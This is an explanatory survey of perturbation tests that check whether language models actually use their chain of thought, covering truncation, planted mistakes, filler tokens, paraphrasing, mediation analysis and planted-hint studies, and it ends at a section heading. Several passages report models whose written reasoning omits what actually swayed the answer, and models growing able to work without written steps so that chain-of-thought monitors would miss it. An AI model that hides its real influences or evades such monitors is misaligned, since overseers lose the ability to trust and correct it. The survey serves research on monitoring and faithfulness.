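# Perturbation tests of whether language models use their chain of thought

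## What it means for a model to use its written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Users first elicited it with prompts like "let's think step by step". Developers now also train "reasoning models", which write at length before they answer or act. Models do better on most mathematical and logical tasks with a chain of thought than without one. The text also looks like an explanation, and people would like to use it as one. A doctor might check it before trusting a diagnosis, and AI companies already run automated monitors over it to catch misbehaviour.

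Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily cause its answer just because it comes first. The model could get the answer from the question alone and write out the working anyway. Perturbation tests check directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The experimenter changes something in a chain of thought (a number, a sentence, sometimes the whole text), leaves the question as it was, and sees whether the answer changes.

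### How a written step carries a result

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this out for the simple case in which the program always takes the likeliest token:

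$$x_{n+i+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\; x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+i})$$

Here TF is the model, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the question, and the remaining tokens are what the model has written so far. The model takes these tokens as input in the same way it takes the question.

In each run of the model, called a forward pass, tokens go through a fixed stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer revises it, using attention to draw on the hidden states at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities, giving a token with logit $z_v$ the probability $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$.

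An answer probability is the probability that the model gives to a particular answer when an answer is due. To measure it, experimenters have to bring the model to that point. Lanham and colleagues ended the reasoning, asked for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probabilities of (A), (B) and so on. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, stopped the chain after the step they were studying and appended the words "The final result is". This produces a forced answer. Its probability can show an effect too small to change the answer, such as a drop from 0.95 to 0.60 for an option that remains the most likely.

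Writing could help a model because, within a pass, results only move up through the layers. If layer 20 works something out at one position, later positions can use it only from layer 21 onward, and the model soon runs out of layers for further work. Once the model writes the result down, it re-enters at the bottom as a token, and all the layers can work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory for this reason, and argue that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. Li and colleagues prove a version of the claim for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They show that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can if it writes $T$ steps, whereas the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in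 sequence if it writes none.

That result is about what some transformer could do. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask instead what an already trained model can do without the content of its chain. They prove that if an experimenter replaces the chain with filler or a restatement of the question, accuracy cannot exceed the best that a constant number of passes could reach on that task. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 0.52 and 0.82. So for those models, the text as a whole matters a great deal on hard problems. But the theorem concerns problems that grow long, and the ceiling for any real benchmark is unknown. The theorem also does not show which sentences of the chain the model's accuracy depends on.

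Models have quickly become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make models monitorable as weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, with models that predict text better also reasoning better without a chain of thought. Experiments on models from 2023 or 2024 may therefore understate how often a current model could reach its answer without written reasoning.

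### The causal picture

Later computation can use a written token but may not use it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes this point in comparing language models to a machine with several tapes. The question is still in the context when the model produces its answer, and attention can reach it as easily as it reaches the reasoning. The question can therefore affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. This direct route causes most of the difficulty in this field.

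Watching the model work normally does not tell the routes apart. Good chains go with right answers, but an easy question will produce both. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point about consistency: an answer may agree perfectly with what the reasoning implies because a shortcut from the question happened to lead to the same place. To separate the routes, the experimenter has to intervene, that is, to set the text to something the model did not write while holding the question fixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, define the effect as

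$$E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

where $Y$ is the answer (scored right or wrong), $Z$ the instruction that carries the question, and $do(X)$ means that the experimenter has put a chosen text in the place of the reasoning. Since $Z$ is the same in both terms, a difference beyond chance has to come from the edited text.

Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show how far the picture can vary within one model. When they put random digits into its reasoning on long addition problems, accuracy went from 0.782 to 0.764, which is no real change. The same treatment on grade-school word problems took it from 0.742 to 0.018. They also ran the experiment the other way round, keeping the reasoning fixed and adding a line to the instruction that suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy on addition fell to 0.228, and on the word problems it did not move. For addition, then, the answer followed the prompt, and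 for word problems it followed the text. (Some of the collapse to 0.018 could be plain copying of a scrambled result.)

The task alone also does not determine whether a model uses its written reasoning. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that random content in GPT-4's reasoning barely lowered its accuracy on the same kind of word problems (0.946 to 0.932), but cut its accuracy on multiplication from 0.816 to 0.040. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter worked solution. On addition, randomizing the thinking barely changed accuracy (0.996 to 0.994), while randomizing the worked solution lowered it to 0.278. The thinking could still have shaped the worked solution, which the experimenters held fixed when they randomized the thinking. They think a language model's behaviour in general is most likely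 "a mixture of reasoning and explaining".

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures both routes with mediation analysis, which splits a cause's total effect into a direct part and a part that goes through something in between. One example question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a second version asks about Neptune instead. Each version has its own reasoning. To measure the direct effect, the paper switches the question to Neptune but keeps the Vulcan reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, it keeps the Vulcan question but swaps in the Neptune reasoning. On grade-school word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points of accuracy and a direct effect of about 1, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. Overall, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given reasoning that supported a different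 one. Researchers still use such measures, and *CASE* (2026) scores models on controlled versions of both effects.

A low indirect effect can reflect behavior that most users would want, such as when a model given a question about Vulcan and an argument about Neptune still answers about Vulcan. The low effect means that the foreign text did not change the answer, but it doesn't establish whether the model would have relied on its own text.

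### One changed number

Lanham and colleagues give a simple example in which 30% of people in an imaginary population own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model has to find the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four. Its chain of thought calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and it answers 7.2%.

Now suppose the experimenter changes 24% to 20% in the reasoning, deletes everything after that point, and lets the model continue. The question still contains 24%.

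If the model answers 6%, an outcome called error propagation, it has almost certainly used the altered line, because 6% follows from that line but not from the question.

An answer of 7.2% is much harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered line and gone straight from question to answer, which is bypass. Or it may have noticed the mismatch and fixed it, which is self-correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) sorts continuations into these three classes and counts a case as self-correction when the model points out the inconsistency in writing. A correction that doesn't appear in the text looks the same as bypass. If the experimenter had left the rest of the chain in place, the model could also have copied 7.2% from a later line.

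Any other answer, such as 15.6%, suggests that the edit disrupted the model's processing. The text had some influence, but there is little reason to think the model used it to calculate the answer.

In the actual run, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the five options, and then chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues present this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The 6% is good evidence that the model was using the altered number. The final letter is much weaker evidence, which is one reason to prefer problems where the model gives a number instead of choosing from a list.

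A single run would not settle much, since the model samples its text at random. It also helps to run a question-only control, which measures how often the model answers 7.2% with no reasoning. If the model is right 95% of the time without a chain, we would expect its answer to survive the edit.

### Decorative and computational steps

Studies divide a chain of thought into steps, which may be sentences, lines or paragraphs. A step is computational if the model uses its content to reach the answer, and decorative if its content has little or no causal effect on the answer. Jia and Mu call computational steps "load-bearing", and Zhao and colleagues call them "true thinking". How much a step affects the answer is a matter of degree, so any count of decorative steps depends on the chosen threshold.

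There are two ways for a step to matter. A step is necessary if the answer changes when the experimenter removes or alters it and keeps everything else. It is sufficient if it can produce the answer when the other steps are gone or altered. Zhao and colleagues measure both with forced answers. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model gives after its full chain, $q$ the question, $C$ the steps before the one under test, and $s$ the step itself, with a prime marking a version in which the numbers are slightly off:

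$$\text{necessity} = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s')$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y^* \mid q, C', s) - P(y^* \mid q, C', s')$$

A model asked to total a bill for 3 crates at 14 and 5 packs at 12 might write three lines: 3 × 14 = 42, then 5 × 12 = 60, then 42 + 60 = 102. Changing the result in the last line to 107 may not affect the answer, because the model can add 42 and 60 again. The last line therefore looks decorative by the necessity test. But if the first two lines are corrupted and the last is left intact, the model may still answer 102, which would make the last line sufficient. The line 3 × 14 = 42 could instead be necessary for the total but not sufficient. A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence that a step is decorative, especially when several steps carry the same information.

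Necessity can also be a property of the whole chain, which is how Korbak and colleagues use the word. They distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without thinking out loud from tasks where it only has a propensity to do so. A chain can be necessary as a whole even if most of its steps are decorative.

### Two links, not one

The discussion so far has concerned whether the text affects the answer. A separate question is whether the text reports the model's internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as how far the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually uses, so faithfulness depends on this second question as well. Many papers conflate the two questions, but Jia and Mu claim only to have tested whether the text affects the answer.

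A model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out of it something that influenced that answer. The clearest case so far is in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, where Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult diagnosis problems. They kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a chain, so the chain cannot have been a rationalization of an answer the model already had. They then removed one fact about the patient at a time and compared how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If the model is right with probability $p_{11}$ when the fact is present and $p_{01}$ when it is absent, then at least $(p_{11}-p_{01})/p_{11}$ of the correct answers given with the fact present depended on it. This lower bound was 19% for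 the patient's sex and 24% for one clinical attribute, but the chains almost never mentioned either influence.

They suggest that a model may need several written lines to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass, leaving no trace of that step in the text. Their bound applies to a set of responses, so it cannot show that any particular chain omitted an influence. Deciding which influences a chain ought to mention also takes some judgement.

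Arcuschin and colleagues give an example that involves no intervention. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the release dates of two films, and then asked the reverse question. It answered Yes 25 times out of 25 to one and 23 out of 25 to the other, giving different dates for the same film. The date in the written reasoning may well have caused each answer, but the text doesn't explain why the date kept changing. They suspect that the model leaned towards Yes from the start, but acknowledge that the wording of the question might instead have changed which date it recalled.

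A chain of thought can also describe a model's computation accurately without affecting its answer. Suppose a model is asked for 7 + 5, writes that 7 plus 5 is 12, and answers 12. If we change the written 12 to 13, a capable model will probably still answer 12. The text did not affect the answer, but it may accurately describe an addition in the hidden states. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion is fixed can still be faithful, though it has more ways to be unfaithful. Editing the text cannot show whether the description is accurate, because the evidence would have to come from inside the model.

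A model's later account of how it reached an answer can't replace a perturbation test. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that insert a fragment into a model's thinking, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer that would be expected to include him. The fragments change what the models write, but the models do not report the influence.

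Experiments with planted hints also belong to the reporting link. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt can sway answers without appearing in the chain of thought. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts both studies, reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve open-weight models. These experiments change the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions the change, while perturbation tests alter the chain of thought itself and examine the resulting answer.

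### The benchmarks

Most perturbation experiments use a few public question sets. A random guess is right half the time on SST-2, a quarter of the time on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, and almost never on AIME.

- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions; MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
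- MMLU: Massive Multitask Language Understanding, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- BIG-Bench Hard: a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models, including multistep arithmetic, object counting and the evaluation of true-or-false expressions.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions, which experts wrote and checked so that outsiders would have trouble guessing the answers.
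- SST-2: sentences from film reviews, which the model has to label as positive or negative.

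## Cutting short or corrupting the whole chain

Perturbation tests in their present form go back to a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They thought a chain of thought could fail to explain an answer in several ways, so they built four tests aimed at different failures. A model that passes one test may still have the other failures.

They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, which they split into sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, and about nine in ten had three to six. Current reasoning models write far more before they answer, so the figures from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use the test designs.

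### Early answering

The simplest test is to cut off a finished chain of thought after some number of sentences and make the model answer at that point. Experimenters do this before the first sentence and after each one, and count how often the early answer matches the one the model gives after the full chain. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably made no difference. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it when the conclusion was already certain.

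The result is a curve, with the share of the chain that the model has seen along the bottom and the match rate up the side. To get one number from it, they measure the area between the curve and the line at 100%, which they call the area over the curve, or AOC. Suppose that for chains of four sentences the match rate is 40% with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and finally 100%. Writing $m_k$ for the match rate after $k$ of $n$ sentences, and joining the points with straight lines:

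$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_{k-1}+m_k}{2} = 1 - \frac{0.45+0.60+0.80+0.95}{4} = 0.30$$

If the match rate had been 95% from the start, the score would have been about 0.04. If it had stayed at 40% until the last sentence and then jumped to 100%, the score would have been about 0.53. The second pattern would also appear if the final sentence just named the answer and the model copied it. Lanham and colleagues calculate a score for each chain length, then average the scores, weighting each by how common that length is.

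Their scores for the first two tests were as follows, with accuracy in percent:

| Question set | Early answering (AOC) | Adding mistakes (AOC) | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
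| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets.

The score has little to do with whether the chain improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score, though the chain raised accuracy there by only about one point. The chain must have changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy, yet the score is at least as high as on several tasks where the chain helped.

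Some of the scores have to be low because the model is usually right with or without a chain. On ARC Easy, its accuracy is 96% in both cases. Even if the two sets of errors never overlap, the answers must match on at least 92% of questions. Unless the match rate is lower with part of the chain than with none, the score can't exceed 0.08, however the model uses its chain. An early-answering score from an easy benchmark therefore gives very little information. AQuA has no such ceiling, because the model gets most of the questions wrong without a chain.

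### Adding mistakes

The altered television percentage in the earlier example came from the second test. A separate language model rewrites one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake. The experimenters discard everything after that sentence, let the original model continue from there, and ask for its answer. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible. If up to a fifth of the edits were poor or harmless, they would lower the scores somewhat.

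Both tests aim to detect post-hoc reasoning, and they rank the eight tasks almost identically, but adding mistakes gives a higher score than truncation on every task. A likely reason is that a mistake gives the model wrong information to follow, rather than just less information. Some of the difference may be noise, since regenerating the rest of the chain would sometimes change the answer even if the sentence before it were correct.

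### Filler tokens and paraphrasing

Writing a chain of thought gives the model extra positions at which to compute, whatever the words are. If the benefit came from these positions, the text might not reflect the computation that produced the answer. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a run of dots, varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question.

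Dots did not raise accuracy on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly with longer runs of dots, perhaps because the model had seen little such text in training. The lack of improvement makes sense because dots let the model compute more in parallel but, unlike written results, don't carry an intermediate result back into the bottom layer for the next pass. The finding holds for that model and those tasks, but later experiments have found settings where filler helps.

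The remaining possibility was that the model's punctuation or choice of words encodes useful information that people can't read. In the paraphrasing test, a language model rewords the first sentence of the chain, or the first two, and so on, and the original model continues from the reworded text. The paraphrasing model isn't given the question, so it can't steer the text towards the right answer. Lanham and colleagues avoided paraphrasing whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which would survive any rewording.

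Accuracy after paraphrasing was close to the original accuracy for almost all tasks. This is good evidence that a hidden code in the exact wording is not a major source of the chain of thought's benefit, though a code in the order of the points could have survived. Unlike in the tests for post-hoc reasoning, a changed answer is the bad sign in this test.

### Larger models

Lanham and colleagues also compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This is the first point on the early-answering curve, and in their data it predicted the full scores well.

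On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six of them, it did so more often than every other size. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, so they may have been too weak to use one. The 175-billion-parameter model could often answer without one.

Lanham and colleagues varied difficulty directly by using addition problems with two to sixteen numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, as did models of a given size on easier problems. They concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a model less capable than the best available. This conclusion assumes that a higher same-answer rate means less faithful reasoning.

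### Splitting a question into subquestions

A model that makes little use of its chain of thought might use it more in a different format. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests two formats. One of the test questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", the model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them one after another in a single text. In "factored decomposition", it answers each subquestion in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question. A final prompt then gives it the original question and the collected answers.

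They tested an early Claude model on 1,200 questions from four sets. The truncation score is the area described above, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the corruption score is the percentage of answers that changed after a planted mistake. The last column shows how many points accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Truncation | Corruption | Loss from wrong suggestion |
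|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no reasoning | 79.7 | – | – | 16.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition looks best on every test but loses about four points of accuracy. Chain-of-thought decomposition is three times as sensitive to mistakes as an ordinary chain and about equally sensitive to truncation, but it is more easily swayed by the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the measures on a common scale and averaged them, and chain-of-thought decomposition scored better overall than an ordinary chain. They make no claim about how much each measure should count, and a different weighting could reverse that ranking.

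The format probably explains part of the rise in sensitivity. The sample decompositions stop at the last subanswer without naming a choice, so the model still has to draw the conclusion from two dates, and one wrong date can change it. An ordinary chain usually repeats itself and states its answer. The model does depend more on the text in the new format, but perhaps only because each line is less redundant.

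### How far the scores track accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes on three families of open models. They could not use Anthropic's models because the company offered only one size of Claude at a time and the method requires adding text partway through the model's output.

They partly reproduced the trend. Larger Llama 2 models more often gave the same answer with and without a chain. In the small Pythia models, this same-answer rate fell and then rose with size, as in the original paper, but the turn came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. On addition, the 13-billion Llama 2 model had the lowest rate for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, so difficulty did not visibly shift the low point. But they tested only three sizes of Llama 2, too few to locate a turning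 point.

Then they looked at why very weak models also scored as unfaithful. Many of them favour a particular letter. A model that picks (A) whatever the question will pick (A) with a chain and without one, and this says nothing about its reasoning. (In the version of TruthfulQA they used, the right answer is always A.) As a control, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a chain, and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

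$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without a chain}}{\text{share of same letters before and after shuffling}}$$

After this correction, the weak models no longer stood out, and the score correlated strongly with accuracy. The $R^2$ between score and accuracy, the share of the variation in one that a straight line can predict from the other, rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the score measures faithfulness, since they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful. A capable model might have learned the reasoning steps in training and be using them internally, even without being prompted to write them down.

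The figure of 0.740 is less damaging than it looks, because the divisor depends on accuracy, which gives accurate models high normalized scores partly by construction. If a model always picks the right option out of four, shuffling leaves that option under its old letter only a quarter of the time, so the divisor is 0.25 and a same-answer rate of 0.9 becomes a score of 3.6. If a model always says (A), the divisor is 1 and normalizing doesn't change the score.

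The objection still holds in a simpler form, since the ARC Easy arithmetic shows that high accuracy forces the answers to agree. Even so, the same-answer rate is a reasonable, if crude, measure of whether a chain as a whole is necessary, because a model that can answer without its chain needs it less. It is a poor measure of whether the text describes what the model did, and it is a poor way to compare two models unless they do about equally well on the question-only control.

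### Reruns on newer models

No one seems to have rerun all four tests on a frontier model from 2026. The closest work is *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applies early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes across languages. Its main finding is that measured faithfulness is higher in languages with less training text. This fits the older pattern, in which models depend more on written reasoning where they are weaker.

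*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared truncation with corruption in reasoning models, including small ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Cutting off the end of the thinking did less damage than inserting a wrong value there, which models often copied. Larger models depended less on the final segment and more on earlier steps. The paper suggests that inference may continue internally after the visible thinking stops. It also says that larger models may simply be better at the questions or have memorized them.

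*Broken Chains* (2026) tested frontier models by restricting Grok, Gemini and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to a fraction of their usual number of tokens on AIME problems. With 10% of the tokens, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none of the problems, while Grok solved 83%. This test measures accuracy under a token limit instead of agreement with a finished chain, so we can't compare the results with the 2023 scores. A zero might also mean that a model ran out of tokens before it answered.

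The Gemini result matters more for interpreting early answering. Gemini got 67% right with no reasoning and 17% with a truncated chain. If half a chain can be that much worse than none, a changed answer after truncation may be caused by the broken text rather than by the loss of the missing sentences. Comparing the answer after each cut with the no-reasoning answer would help separate these two causes.

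### Do the tests measure what they claim?

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers, so they could not check whether their tests were accurate or say how much weight to give each one.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness because they only compare outputs. The experimenter changes some text and checks whether the new answer fits with the old one. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but a self-consistent model might still produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results.

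They also object that the corruption tests assume the model needs its chain. If it can answer from the question alone, as in the 7 + 5 example, it may ignore a planted mistake, and the test will mark it as unfaithful.

The first argument seems right about faithfulness, but it doesn't affect the narrower causal claim. If the answer changes by more than chance would explain, the edited text still caused the change, whatever happened inside the model. The second argument does affect the causal claim, but only when the answer stays the same.

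Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created the missing ground truth by editing models so that the reason for an answer was known. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one version of a model to represent her as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first version, an explanation that mentions research is faithful and one that mentions law is not, so a good metric should score the first explanation higher. Random scoring would do so half the time.

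On these factual questions, the tests of Lanham and colleagues preferred the faithful explanation at the following rates:

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |

The filler test did well on one model and worse than guessing on the other. Across all four kinds of question, only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 every time, and its lead over chance was statistically significant in five of the eight cases. On questions that need several facts in a row, no test beat chance by a significant margin.

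These scores use the size of the change in the answer's probability. With the original yes-or-no versions, the filler-token score on Qwen dropped from 0.824 to 0.008. Most of that drop must come from ties, which count as failures, since both explanations usually get the same verdict. The drop is still a good reason to record probabilities as well as whether the answer flipped.

The benchmark is limited because Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves, and a sentence about Rihanna's job is very different from a chain of calculations. The edits also failed on more than half of the analogy questions, but they worked almost every time on the factual ones, so failed edits can't explain Gemma's 0.280.

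For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), annotators read a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and marked whether the reasoning was faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked a common score against these labels. The score removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, and a bigger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it ranked the faithful one higher only 35% of the time. A second score, related to early answering, measures how much the answer shifts as the chain grows, and it ranked the faithful chain higher 37% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so both scores tended to rank chains in the opposite order to the human labels.

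Angdembay and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a model that needs the text to reach its answer cannot. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by 0.23 on average when annotators thought the reasoning was genuine, and by 0.41 when they thought it was a rationalization. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer is coupled to the text.

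A perturbation test is meant to measure something close to that coupling, so the result counts more against reading the score as faithfulness than against the test itself. The labels are also somewhat suspect. The annotators' instructions listed gaps, contradictions and missing steps as signs of unfaithful reasoning, and a reader can spot those without knowing anything about the model's computation. In this data, 69% of the chains marked unfaithful also ended in a wrong answer, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong.

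*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current metrics as proxies because no gold standard exists. It trains models to do better on one metric, checks which of the others improve, and recommends using several metrics together.

### When a chain fails a hint test and passes a corruption test

Planted-hint experiments have produced some of the best-known evidence that models' written reasoning is unfaithful. A typical hint is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its chain of thought never mentions the professor, the chain counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava ran such a test on three small open models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). In every setting, at least 80% of the chains failed. They then applied other tests to the failed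 chains.

First they replaced each chain with a single "...", leaving the hint in the question. If the model still answers B, it did not need the chain to reach that answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed. The highest figure for the small models was 60%, when black squares marked the hinted option. With two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the figure reached 72%. But when metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, the larger models almost always kept it, except for Qwen on one question set. For the Llama models, a test that removes individual steps from a model's weights often gave higher figures than replacing the chain with dots.

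They also split the hint's effect into two routes, as Paul and colleagues did with the Vulcan and Neptune questions. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose answer B has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and plain chain. Adding the hint (the professor's opinion) to the question while keeping the plain chain might raise it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint and using the chain the model wrote after seeing it might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. This second increase comes from the chain, since the hint is no longer in the question.

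For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero in all three small models on all three question sets, although the chains never mentioned the hint. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied by model and task, but the direct effect was generally larger for metadata and the indirect effect for black squares. Unusually, Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect under the metadata hint, so the chain lowered the probability of the answer that the hint favoured. An indirect effect can also arise when the model copies an answer named in the chain, so it doesn't show that the model followed the argument.

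Another of their arguments is weaker. They reason that if a chain omits the hint only for lack of space, sampling more chains should eventually produce one that mentions it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned it came close to 0.9 for one model, gemma-3-4b. But a model that mentions the hint 13% of the time, independently in each chain, would reach about the same figure, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. They point out that the curves for the other two hints stayed nearly flat in the small models, which they think random mentions would not produce. But the curves would also be flat if those models almost never mention such hints.

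The language model used to detect mentions of the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall, though the conclusions held when the researchers repeated the filler and weight-editing tests on chains that contained no words from the hint. The filler test scored near chance on multi-fact questions in the researchers' own earlier benchmark (0.515 and 0.470), and the newer paper relies on it for questions of that type.

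Even so, the mediation results make a good case that a chain can omit the hint and still help to produce the answer. Hint tests and corruption tests disagree about such chains because a hint test checks whether the text mentions the hint, while a corruption test checks whether changing the text changes the answer. The professor's opinion can lead the model to write an argument for B, which can then lead it to answer B. If the argument doesn't mention the opinion, the chain fails a hint test but passes a corruption test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain complete if it captures the information in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if the model needs it to produce the answer.

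Zaman and Srivastava argue that the omission should be called incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, since any account of a computation spread over billions of parameters has to leave things out. That is a fair defence when the missing item is minor, but in these experiments the missing item is the reason the answer changed. A monitor checking the chain for outside influence would find no sign of it, even if the model had used every line of the chain.

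## Altering one step and measuring the model's confidence in its answer

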